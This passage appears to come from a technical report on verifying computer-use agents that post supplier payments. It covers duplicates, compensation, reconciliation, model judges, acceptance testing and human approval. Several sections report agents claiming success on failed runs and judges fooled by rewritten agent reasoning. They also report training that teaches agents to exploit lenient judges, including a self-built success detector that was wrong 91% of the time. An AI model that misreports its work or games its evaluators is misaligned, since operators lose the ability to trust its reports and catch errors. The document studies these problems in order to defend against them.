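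14 × (1 − 0.95*v*)

If nine of the 14 are visible, the search finds 8.55 on average and the agent duplicates the other 5.45. If none are visible, the agent duplicates all 14, as it would if it retried without searching. Searching a few minutes too early can therefore cause far more duplicates than the search's 5% error rate does.

An empty search is also weaker evidence that a payment is missing when the agent searches too early. After all the records have appeared, an average of 6.7 searches find nothing, six because the payment is really missing and 0.7 because the search overlooked it. The chance that a payment exists despite an empty search is then 0.7/6.7, or about 10%. While five records are still invisible, the chance is 5.45/11.45, or about 48%.

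Whether a 10% risk is acceptable depends on the cost of each error. Repeating the payment has the lower expected cost if a duplicate costs less than about 8.6 times (6/0.7) as much as an omission. After the early search, the limit is only 1.1 times. An omission may lead to a late fee, and a duplicate may require asking the supplier to return the money. The agent could instead refer every empty search to a clerk, who would get six or seven cases per 1,000 payments. That would probably cost less than either error.

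The search can also match the wrong payment. If this happened in 5% of the cases with no record, it would add 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 omissions. A unique reference reduces both kinds of search error.

### Repairing a wrong effect

Some duplicates will still get through. Sah and colleagues classify effects as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. An agent can restore a setting by switching it back. Most ledgers don't let it erase a posted payment, but it can compensate with a reversing entry of −4,180.00, which corrects the balance and leaves both entries visible. It cannot take back an email the supplier has read.

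Longer tasks need a plan for undoing several steps. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed one for database work that runs for a long time. They split the work into a sequence of smaller transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and pair the steps with compensating transactions that counter their effects. The database then guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensation amends the part that ran. If the work stops after step *j*, the full order is

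*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

where *C*ⱼ compensates for *T*ⱼ. In the accounts package, *T*₁ might post the payment, *T*₂ mark the invoice as paid, and *T*₃ email the supplier. If the work has to stop after *T*₂, the agent first reopens the invoice and then reverses the payment. The email belongs at the end because it has no compensating action, and the agent should send it only after confirming the other steps.

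Other work can run between the steps of a saga, so compensation does not restore the earlier state exactly. For example, a colleague may have read the wrong balance before it was corrected and refused another payment. Li counts a duplicate charge as an error even if the agent refunds it, because the customer was still charged.

When an agent works through a screen, no database guarantees that the compensating reversal will run. The click that posts it can freeze like the original click, and a second reversal would leave the balance wrong by 4,180.00 in the other direction. The reversal therefore needs its own reference, such as "20731-REV", and its own read-back. Before posting the reversal, the agent or a clerk should open both payments and confirm that they settle the same invoice.

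Until the bank file goes out at 23:00, reversing the duplicate payment in the ledger can usually keep it out of the file. After that, the company has to ask the bank to recall the payment or the supplier to return it, and a reversing entry alone would leave the ledger inconsistent with the bank's records.

### Reconciling at the end of the day

Reconciliation compares two sets of records that should agree. At the end of each day, a program can count the approved invoices and add up their amounts, then do the same for the payments in the ledger. If the ledger has one payment too many and its total is 4,180.00 too high, the clerk knows what kind of error to look for and can search for that amount.

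Counts and totals fail when errors cancel. Suppose the agent pays one invoice twice and omits another for the same amount:

| Invoice | Amount approved | Amount in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| INV-20731 | 4,180.00 | 4,180.00, entered twice |
| INV-20738 | 2,600.00 | 2,600.00 |
| INV-20745 | 4,180.00 | none |
| Count | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10,960.00 | 10,960.00 |

Both checks pass. Accountants sometimes add a hash total, a sum of numbers that has no meaning except as a check. The approved invoice numbers add up to 62,214 and those in the ledger to 62,200, which exposes the error. But a hash total of invoice numbers would miss two payments with their suppliers swapped. Matching every line by reference, supplier and amount catches both errors, and a program can do it for 1,000 payments in seconds.

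The choice of records to compare is just as important. *FinalityBench* (2026) simulates orders that pass through a payment processor, a ledger and a bank. If a settlement message arrives twice, the processor's record looks normal, the ledger posts the money twice, and the bank statement shows two lines with nothing to link them. The duplicate shows up only when the ledger or bank statement is compared with the processor's record.

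Comparing the ledger with the bank's records would not reveal a duplicate supplier payment, because the package would have sent both payments to the bank. The comparison therefore has to include the list of approved invoices, which the agent did not write. The company can run it shortly before 23:00, while it can still keep a duplicate out of the bank file.

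## Using a model to judge finished runs

A company can check payments against approved invoices because the invoices provide a list of correct answers. Much office work, such as reformatting a report, has no such list, and writing a scoring script for a one-off task, as benchmark designers do for their tasks, would take longer than the task itself. Many developers therefore use a model, called a judge, to decide whether the agent completed the task. They give the judge the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of screenshots, reasoning and actions in one run.

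Model judges can also assess old recordings when there is no longer a live system to inspect. People can do this too, but slowly. Labeling 1,019 runs for *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) took about 800 hours of human work, or roughly 47 minutes per run.

### What a judge receives

In the set-up that Sun and colleagues tested, the judge gets the user's instruction, the last five screenshots and the text of every step. The text includes the agent's reasoning and actions, so it usually ends with the agent's own claim that the task is complete. The judge writes a short explanation and answers "SUCCESS" or "FAIL". It works only from the recording, whereas VeriCUA can inspect the live system.

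For a supplier payment that takes 25 actions, the last five screenshots might begin after the agent has filled in the form and clicked Post. The judge's only evidence of the amount would then be the text, which records that the agent typed 4180.00. If the remote session dropped a keystroke and the form held 418.00, the judge's input would not show the error.

### The OSReward test

The 1,019 runs come from websites, Windows, Ubuntu (a version of Linux) and Android phones. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models carried out the tasks, each in up to 100 steps. Three people independently labelled each run after reviewing all of its screenshots, reasoning and actions. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures.

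The labels also depend on recordings. If a database record disappeared after the last screenshot, the annotators would probably have labelled the run a success. The test therefore measures how well a model interprets a recording, and a good score doesn't mean the model can detect a lost write.

Sun and colleagues also built a hard set of 284 runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on. Failures make up 70% of the set, and many of them look like completed tasks.

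Overall accuracy hides the kind of mistake a judge makes, so the results also include two other measures:

- Success recall is the share of truly successful runs that the judge accepts.
- Failure recall is the share of truly failed runs that the judge rejects.

These are the results for six of the 27 judges:

| Judge | Accuracy, full set | Success recall | Failure recall | Accuracy, hard set | Success recall | Failure recall |
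|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

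On the hard set, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged about 70% of the successful runs and about 70% of the failed ones. A program that always answered "fail" would also score 69.7%, but it would be useless because it would reject every success. Claude Opus 4.8 still misjudged about three in ten of these runs, where a second opinion would be most valuable. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every run. The newest of these models date from the first half of 2026, so current ones may do better.

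The judges were worse at noticing side effects. For the successful runs, they also rated whether the agent had done anything the task did not call for. The best judge, GPT-5.5, scored 58.7%, while giving every run the same rating would score 50%. Such a judge would be poor protection against an agent that pays the right invoice but also changes the supplier's bank account number.

### Why judges accept failed runs

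Across all 27 judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. For the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one, partly because the set contains more failures than successes. Claude Opus 4.8 leaned only slightly toward acceptance, wrongly accepting 11.1% of the failures and wrongly rejecting 8.9% of the successes, but many cheaper judges were far more lenient.

In one typical false success, an agent entered a plausible formula in the spreadsheet program Calc and saved the file. The formula returned zero, although the source figures visible in the sheet were not zero. The agent had taken the steps it reported, and several judges accepted the run despite the wrong result. In another case, the task required the command "git status", and judges accepted the agent's account even though the command never appeared in the terminal.

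Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the text. They removed parts of the judges' input and counted how many verdicts changed:

| Change | Verdicts that changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | 22.7% | 7.2 points lower |
| Remove only the reasoning | 11.6% | 1.8 points lower |
| Show different screenshots, or fewer | 5–7% | less than half a point |
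| Run the same judge again with some randomness | 6–9% | little change |

Changing the screenshots had no more effect than running the judge again. But the judge always had at least one screenshot, so the experiment doesn't show that judges could work without any. It also doesn't prove that the agent's claims cause the leniency, because the text included a list of actions, which is real evidence about a run, and removing the text made the judges less accurate overall.

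*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests how an agent's claims affect the judge by rewriting the reasoning in 800 web runs and leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one run, the agent clicked 31 March instead of 30 March, and the judge correctly failed it. Given rewritten reasoning in which the agent claimed to have selected the right date, the same judge passed the run. Inventing progress in this way raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate for failed runs by more than 20 percentage points. An ordinary agent's mistaken optimism may be less persuasive than these deliberate rewrites.

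When Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's scoring scripts, 88% of the disagreements were runs that the judge accepted and the script marked as failed. In runs of more than 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed runs they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The scripts contain errors too, so not every disagreement is a judge error.

Some judges are too strict, however. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges read the actions, shortened reasoning and final page of 292 web runs, without screenshots. The generative judges, which write their answers as text, accepted only 35% to 65% of the successful runs, and 77% to 89% of the runs they accepted were successful. A more lenient judge, Kev-4B, accepted 88.0% of the successful runs, but only 65.3% of the runs it accepted were successful. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026)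 describes several reasons why judges wrongly reject runs. The judge may rely too heavily on the last screenshot and overlook earlier evidence, or the change may be invisible, as when an app deletes an item from its database. In such cases, the judge needs other evidence to decide with any confidence.

### Why voting adds little

If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right in

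0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 ≈ 97%

of cases. In OSReward, a vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point, at several times the cost, because they tend to fail on the same runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.71. Kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is how often two judges agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

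For 99% of the runs, at least one of the judges gave the right answer, but you can't tell which one from a vote. Asking a judge to reason for longer raised the scores of weak models by up to 2.8 points and those of the strongest by less than half a point.

### How many accepted runs are false

Suppose a share *q* of an agent's runs truly succeed, and the judge has success recall *s* and failure recall *f*. The share of accepted runs that are false is

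(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) / [*qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)]

These are the results for 1,000 runs, using the recalls of Claude Opus 4.8:

| True successes | Recalls from | Accepted runs | False among them | Good runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Full set | 751 | 22 (3%) | 71 |
| 80% | Hard set | 619 | 61 (10%) | 242 |
| 50% | Full set | 511 | 56 (11%) | 45 |

Without a judge, 20% of the runs in the first row would be false successes if the agent reported them all as complete. With the judge, 3% of approved runs are false successes, which is a real improvement. But someone paying suppliers would not accept 22 missing or wrong payments among 751 approved ones, and would also have to look into 249 rejected runs, 71 of which were fine.

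The second row is a stress case because it applies the hard-set rates to every run, while most real work also includes easy runs. The third row shows that a pass from the same judge is much weaker evidence of success when the agent fails more often.

The calculation also assumes that failures are equally easy to spot whichever agent produced them. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found otherwise in 1,106 web runs by four agents. One judge based on GPT-4o accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent, and judges were generally more likely to accept the failures of more capable agents. As agents improve, their remaining failures may therefore look more like successes, which would make the hard-set rates more realistic.

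### Rules about evidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, divide the judging into four jobs, each done by a model:

1. A selector picks the steps that matter most and states what each should have changed on the screen.
2. A verifier compares the screenshots from before and after each of those steps and answers "success", "failure" or "uncertain".
3. A reviewer looks for gaps, such as a form that nobody saved, and sends them back for checking.
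4. A final judge reads the whole exchange and decides. It can also answer "uncertain".

The verifier also receives the agent's reasoning but is instructed to use it "only to infer intent, never as evidence". If crucial evidence is missing, the verifier must answer "uncertain".

The reviewer can catch errors that the verifier misses. In one run, an agent had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note on a phone. It typed "Hello, world!" with a small w, did not save the note and reported success. The verifier passed all four selected steps and explicitly approved the capitalisation. A judge that decided at this point would have accepted the run. The reviewer then flagged the capital letter, the missing save and the cursor position, and after another round of checks the final judge rejected the run.

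Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,409 runs with scripted labels, about half of them successes. Precision is the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded. All the rows use the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Success recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL, which checks the screens one after another | 67.4% | 66.6% | 69.0% |
| ZeroGUI, which checks the last two screens | 79.6% | 85.5% | 70.9% |
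| OS-Themis without the reviewer | 86.9% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| OS-Themis | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.3% |

At an 80% true success rate, these figures imply that about 2% of the runs OS-Themis accepts would actually be failures, compared with 4% for ZeroGUI. The reviewer made OS-Themis stricter, but also led it to reject more good runs. On a separate set of web runs with the same model, OS-Themis accepted only 54.4% of the successful runs, and 76.1% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. It needed about 14 model calls and two minutes per run.

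The study did not measure the "uncertain" answer separately, so we don't know how much it helps. For payments, the final judge's instructions would also need to be stricter. They let the judge accept a run without the verifier's confirmation if the history makes success look obvious, and false successes often have such a history.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *CUAAudit*, offer some evidence on when to call a result uncertain. They had five older models judge runs from only the instruction and the final screenshot. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 91%, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the two best models disagreed substantially on harder tasks. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement as a sign that the judges need more evidence. Using a second judge this way is better than voting, although it can't catch mistakes that both judges make.

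Each model also gave a probability of success. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is that probability and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.074 on OSWorld, where 23% of its verdicts were wrong. If the cut-off between "done" and "not done" was 50%, each wrong verdict adds at least 0.25 to the sum, so errors account for at least 0.058 of the score. The probabilities behind the wrong verdicts must therefore mostly have been close to 50%, and referring uncertain verdicts to a person would have caught many of the errors. This is a surprisingly good result for an old model given one screenshot, and it needs repeating with current judges before anyone relies on it.

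### Training a stricter judge

Sun and colleagues also trained two judges, called OS-Shepherd, with 9 and 35 billion parameters. They collected verdicts from several strong judges on a separate set of runs and kept only the runs on which the judges nearly all agreed. The first training stage used 96,600 examples from these runs. The second used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes that the model judged correctly only some of the time.

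| Judge | Success recall, full set | Failure recall, full set | Success recall, hard set | Failure recall, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B model before training | 98.9% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| 35B model before training | 92.4% | 74.5% | 83.7% | 36.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 60.1% |

If 80% of runs truly succeed and recall matches the full-set results, training the smaller model cuts the share of failed runs among those it accepts from about 9% to 4%. It also raises the number of good runs rejected per 1,000 from 9 to 107. The second training stage left overall accuracy about the same, mainly reducing wrong acceptances while adding wrong rejections. This is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance does much more harm than a wrong rejection.

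OS-Shepherd's training labels come from judges that miss some of the same failures. If all of the judges mark a certain kind of failed run as successful, the new model learns to do so too. More data of the same kind would not fix this.

The main attraction of OS-Shepherd-9B is its price. Judging all 1,019 runs costs about $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B, $45 with GPT-5.5 and $86 with Claude Opus 4.8. Even the most expensive of these costs less than nine cents per run, so a company checking payments has little reason to save money on the judge. The savings matter more for training agents, because even a modest training run needs about 51,000 verdicts, which would cost roughly $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

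*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes a lighter remedy that repeatedly revises the judge's written criteria, using a small set of runs with known outcomes, and leaves the model unchanged. A company could do this with a few dozen payments that its clerks have already checked against the ledger.

### Withholding the agent's account

If an agent's claim of success can mislead a judge, leaving the claim out might help, but none of these studies removed only the closing claim. In the nearest experiment, Sun and colleagues removed all the reasoning and kept the actions, and average accuracy fell by 1.8 points. That average does not show whether wrong acceptances became rarer, so leaving out the claim could still be worthwhile for someone who cares mostly about those.

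Warning the judge is easier but only partly effective. In *Gaming the Judge*, a warning not to trust the reasoning reduced the rise in wrong acceptances from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Sun and colleagues found their judges lenient even though they had told them that the history might falsely claim success.

Removing the agent's account would not make judges strict. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people at work, which contain actions and screenshots but no agent's reasoning. Each person recorded two similar tasks, and the researchers created failures by swapping the two tasks' instructions. In every failure, therefore, the person did competent work on the wrong request. In one 115-step recording, the instruction is to put a triangle in a logo, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports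 it correctly.

On the harder part of this test, Qwen 3.6 35B accepted 56% of the failed runs when it received the whole recording at once. GPT-5.5 accepted 19%, but it rejected 44% of the successful runs. Giving GPT-5.5 tools to search the recording and open individual screenshots raised its average recall from 68.6% to 80.9%. The same tools lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's average recall from 77.6% to 70.4%. Tools seem to help only if the model can identify what to look for.

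The evidence favours keeping the list of actions, treating the agent's statements about results as claims to check, and giving a strong judge access to the full recording. Giving the judge the written postconditions too would provide specific things to look for, such as a triangle or an amount of 4,180.00. This combination is plausible, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### Training an agent on a judge's mistakes

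If a judge gives the rewards in reinforcement learning, its wrong acceptances reward failure. Li and colleagues analyse a simple case with one kind of success and one kind of failure. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the judge gives 1 point for each accepted run, the expected reward is

(1 − *f*) + (*s* + *f* − 1)*p*

The factor *s* + *f* − 1 measures how much an extra success is worth. With Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, the factor is 0.80 using its recalls on the full set and 0.40 using its recalls on the hard set. For Qwen3-VL-30B on the hard set, it is 0.003, so training would get almost no useful signal from such runs. In this simple case, a lenient judge slows learning but does not reverse it.

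Real failures come in many kinds, and a judge may accept some of them more often than it accepts correct runs. Suppose it accepts 91% of correct payments but 95% of runs in which the agent pays the first supplier with a similar name and confidently reports success. Training on the judge's verdicts would then favour the wrong payments. It could also teach an agent to skip its own checks if they add steps and the judge accepts runs without them.

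*OS-Themis* includes a direct comparison of judges as sources of reward. Li and colleagues trained two small models on phone tasks and then measured their success with the benchmark's own scripts:

| Source of rewards | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| ZeroGUI | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| SEAgent, a trained judge | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| OS-Themis | 51.3% | 54.7% |

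Every judge helped, and the most accurate one helped most, though the differences are small enough that repeating the experiment might change some of the ranking. In another experiment, the models learned by imitating recorded runs. Training on all 15,110 recordings, including the failures, made both models worse, while training only on the runs that OS-Themis accepted improved them by 6.9 and 5.0 points.

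The clearest measured case of an agent learning a judge's mistakes comes from robotics. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that Luo and colleagues trained against a learned reward model, which raised task success by 10.2 points but also raised failures involving the wrong object by 10.9 points. When they used the simulator's own task-completion signal, success also rose, but wrong-object failures increased by only 1.6 points, which was not a significant change. In office work, the equivalent failure would be paying the wrong supplier. The same paper describes an agent that built its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 attempts. The detector later declared success on 699 attempts, and 91% of those judgments were wrong.

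The judge's scores rise whether the agent improves or just learns to satisfy the judge. Developers can detect the second case by keeping some tasks with scripted checks out of training, then comparing the success rate on those checks with the judge's success rate during training. If the judge's rate rises steadily while the scripted rate stays flat, the agent is probably learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

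## Setting the amount of checking and testing before use

Judges, read-backs and approvals all take time or money, so a company has to decide how many a task needs before letting an agent do it. That depends mainly on how often the agent fails without anyone noticing, and on how much damage such a failure does.

### How small error rates grow

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, steps fail independently, and one failed step makes the run fail. A run of *N* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ᴺ.

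| | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% success per step | 74% | 4% |
| The same, but checks catch and repair 90% of failures | 97% | 73% |

The expense claim described earlier took 493 steps, so a run of 318 is not extreme. The checks help so much because they cut the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, at which about 73% of 318-step runs finish correctly (0.999³¹⁸). To finish 99% of such runs correctly, the agent could leave an error unrepaired only about once in 32,000 steps.

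The second row assumes that the agent repairs every failure it catches. If it catches 90% of failures but can repair only half of those, and stops when it can't, 17 of 100 long runs will succeed, 76 will stop with a known problem, and about seven will finish with an unnoticed error. The success rate is poor, but those seven false successes are far fewer than the 96 the agent would produce with no checks.

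Agents may be worse at repairing errors than at detecting them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it excludes every case in which a repair worked. For computer-use agents, *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that returning an agent to a known good state worked better than resetting the whole environment.

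### When errors are not independent

In practice, earlier errors affect later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. Most models were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best in the main comparison had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell further. The planted errors had much less effect on models that reason before answering, so this problem may matter less for current agents. But if an agent selects the wrong supplier at step 5, that supplier is still selected at step 20, even if the model reasons well in between.

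Errors that come in groups can also make the formula too pessimistic. In 100 runs of 30 steps, a 1% error rate produces about 30 errors. These spoil about 26 runs if they are independent, but only about six if they come five at a time, for example because the agent has opened the wrong company's ledger. Each spoiled run then has five errors to fix. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes real results as closer to this grouped pattern, with runs that either go well or fail badly. It treats independence as a useful baseline that has not been confirmed.

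The baseline fits some data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person explained agents' results on software and research tasks about as well as a more complicated curve. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 50 seconds. Nobody has shown that the same holds for work in an accounts package, so a company needs to measure whole runs of its own task instead of multiplying the success rates of individual steps.

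### Testing before use

An acceptance test is a trial that a system must pass before an organisation relies on it. For the supplier payment, it needs a test copy of the accounts package and a set of invoices that resembles the real workload, including closed periods, invoices that somebody has already paid, and suppliers with similar names. A checker with its own access then compares the stored records with the written postconditions, and sorts each run by what the agent reported and what the record shows:

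| | The record is correct | The record is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports success | Success | Silent failure |
| The agent reports a problem | False alarm, which may lead to a duplicate | Visible failure |

A single success rate doesn't distinguish failures that an agent flags from failures that it reports as successes. Two agents may each get 950 of 1,000 payments right. If the first asks for help with the remaining 50, clerks have 50 payments to enter. If the second reports its 50 failures as complete, the company has 50 wrong records and doesn't know which ones they are.

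*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question about it. The study uses one set of cases to choose the cheapest rule for sending answers to a human reviewer, then tests that rule unchanged on different cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76%, the system with GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, while the one with Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. How well a system identifies its own doubtful cases can therefore matter more than a small difference in accuracy. A 76% target is far too low for payments, and the calculation relies on an assumed accuracy for the reviewers.

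### Running each task more than once

An agent that enters an invoice correctly once may fail on the same invoice the next time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times.

Their measure of reliability is the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. If a task succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is

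C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. A task with eight successes in ten runs scores 56/120, or 47%, for *k* = 3. The final figure is the average over all tasks. It separates agents that an ordinary success rate cannot. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the rest scores 50% for *k* = 3, while one that completes every task in five runs out of ten scores 8%. The first agent is much easier to use, because the company can give it only the tasks it always completes.

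The researchers then changed one thing at a time to see what made the results vary. These are the shares of tasks on which all three runs succeeded:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen between runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions, and a plan refined twice from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

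Clearer instructions helped all three models, but the researchers wrote them using the scoring script, so the gains are an optimistic estimate. A company that writes down its postconditions might get some of the same benefit. Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The researchers suspect this is because Claude often worked through code and the model writing the feedback missed changes that didn't show on the screen.

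They also removed the randomness from three smaller models, so that the same input always produced the same output. Reliability improved for two and fell for the third, and none became consistent. Small differences in timing or on the screen can still change what an agent does, so repeated tests are needed even with a "deterministic" setting. The study did not count silent failures separately, and newer agents probably do better, but its design would suit an acceptance test well.

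### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose that an acceptance test produces no silent failures at all. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

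*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, if n test runs produce no silent failures, the rate of such failures is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Thirty clean runs therefore support a rate below about 1 in 10, and 3,000 support a rate below about 1 in 1,000. A demonstration with 30 perfect payments is weak evidence of reliability. If one run fails silently, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and a company needs about 4,700 runs to support a rate below 1 in 1,000.

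The runs have to resemble real work and differ from one another. Ten runs on each of 300 invoices give less information than runs on 3,000 different invoices, because an agent that misreads an invoice once will often misread it again. The checker also has to detect the failures. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit on the failure rate after 3,000 clean runs rises to about 1 in 800. The company can measure the checker by planting errors, such as a shortened reference or a draft that looks posted. If the checker catches all 100 planted errors, the same rule limits its miss rate to about 3%, at least for those kinds of errors.

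Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean one wrong payment a month for a company that makes 1,000 payments a month. Testing for an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 runs, and a new version of the model or the accounts package could make the result obsolete before the test ended. Testing therefore cannot replace a check on every payment when errors would have serious consequences.

### What checking costs

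*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) timed two agents from 2025 on 39 desktop tasks. Agent S2 used a model call after each action to check whether it had worked, and these calls took 33.6% of the total time. GTA1 had no such check, but spent 22.5% of its time choosing among several proposed actions before each step. Planning took more than half of the time in both. Taking screenshots used less than 2% of the time, so most of the time spent on checking goes to a large model processing the screenshot. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the agents sent their whole history to the model each time.

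The agents were very slow. One took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a person under 30 seconds. The researchers also conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, but the true multiple is probably lower, because they derive it from a score that also penalises steps wasted on failed tasks. Guan and colleagues tested newer models on much shorter tasks and found that even the fastest set-up took 3.7 times as long as a person.

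The cost in money is less clear. Abhyankar and colleagues report an average of $2.43 per task for GTA1, but the model charges they list for the 39 tasks total about $307, or $7.87 per task. At those rates, 3,000 test runs would cost between $7,000 and $24,000. Current agents may cost much less or more, depending on the model and the number of tokens. Having a judge assess a finished run is cheap by comparison.

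Checks can also save money by ending useless work early. In one run, GTA1 had to change the browser's default search engine. Its planning model kept detecting that the list on the screen had not changed, while a second model kept clicking in the wrong place. These failed attempts took 18 steps and 27 minutes and cost $8.47. A rule that stops the agent after three failed attempts would have avoided most of this time and expense. Another option is to check less often. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) describes a phone agent that cut the overhead of its self-checks to 10% by running them only on demand.

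Whether a check is worth its price is a simple calculation. Suppose that 0.5% of entries fail silently, and that a read-back costs $0.30 and catches 95% of them. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of good entries, each of which takes $5 of a clerk's time, so the full cost is about $0.35 per entry. The check pays for itself if an undetected failure costs more than

0.35 / (0.005 × 0.95) ≈ $74

A wrong payment of 4,180.00 easily passes that threshold. A typing error in an internal note does not.

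### Matching checks to consequences

Most companies won't know these rates precisely, but they can sort tasks by what happens if nobody notices a mistake. A reasonable scheme might look like this:

| Action | Before the action | After it | Role for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft report | Confirm that the target has not moved | Confirm that the file opens | Reads the draft anyway |
| Change a supplier's phone number | Compare the field with the request | Reopen the record | Checks a random sample |
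| Post a payment that the company can still reverse | Compare every field with the invoice, using code | Read back in a new session, and reconcile daily | Resolves doubtful cases |
| Email a customer | Compare the recipient, text and attachments with the request | Look for a rejected message | Approves sensitive or unusual messages |
| Release a payment to the bank | Match the stored record to the invoice, and confirm the bank account | Check the bank's itemised report | Approves before release |

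The harm an error can do depends on more than the amount of money. A small payment to a new bank account deserves more attention than a large one to an account the company has used for years, because the small payment may be a fraudster's test. A hundred small errors of the same kind can also do more harm than one big error, so the limit should apply to the whole batch as well as to each entry.

### People as checkers

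Approval should come just before the first step that nobody can undo. In the payment example, that step is the release of the bank file at 23:00, not the click on Post. By then the payment is recorded, so the approver can check the ledger entry instead of what the agent intended to type. For an email, approval has to come before the agent clicks Send.

People who are asked to approve every step mostly learn to say yes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that human review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often approval works. But research on browser warnings, reviewed in *Let the Agent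 Do It?* (2026), also found that people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it.

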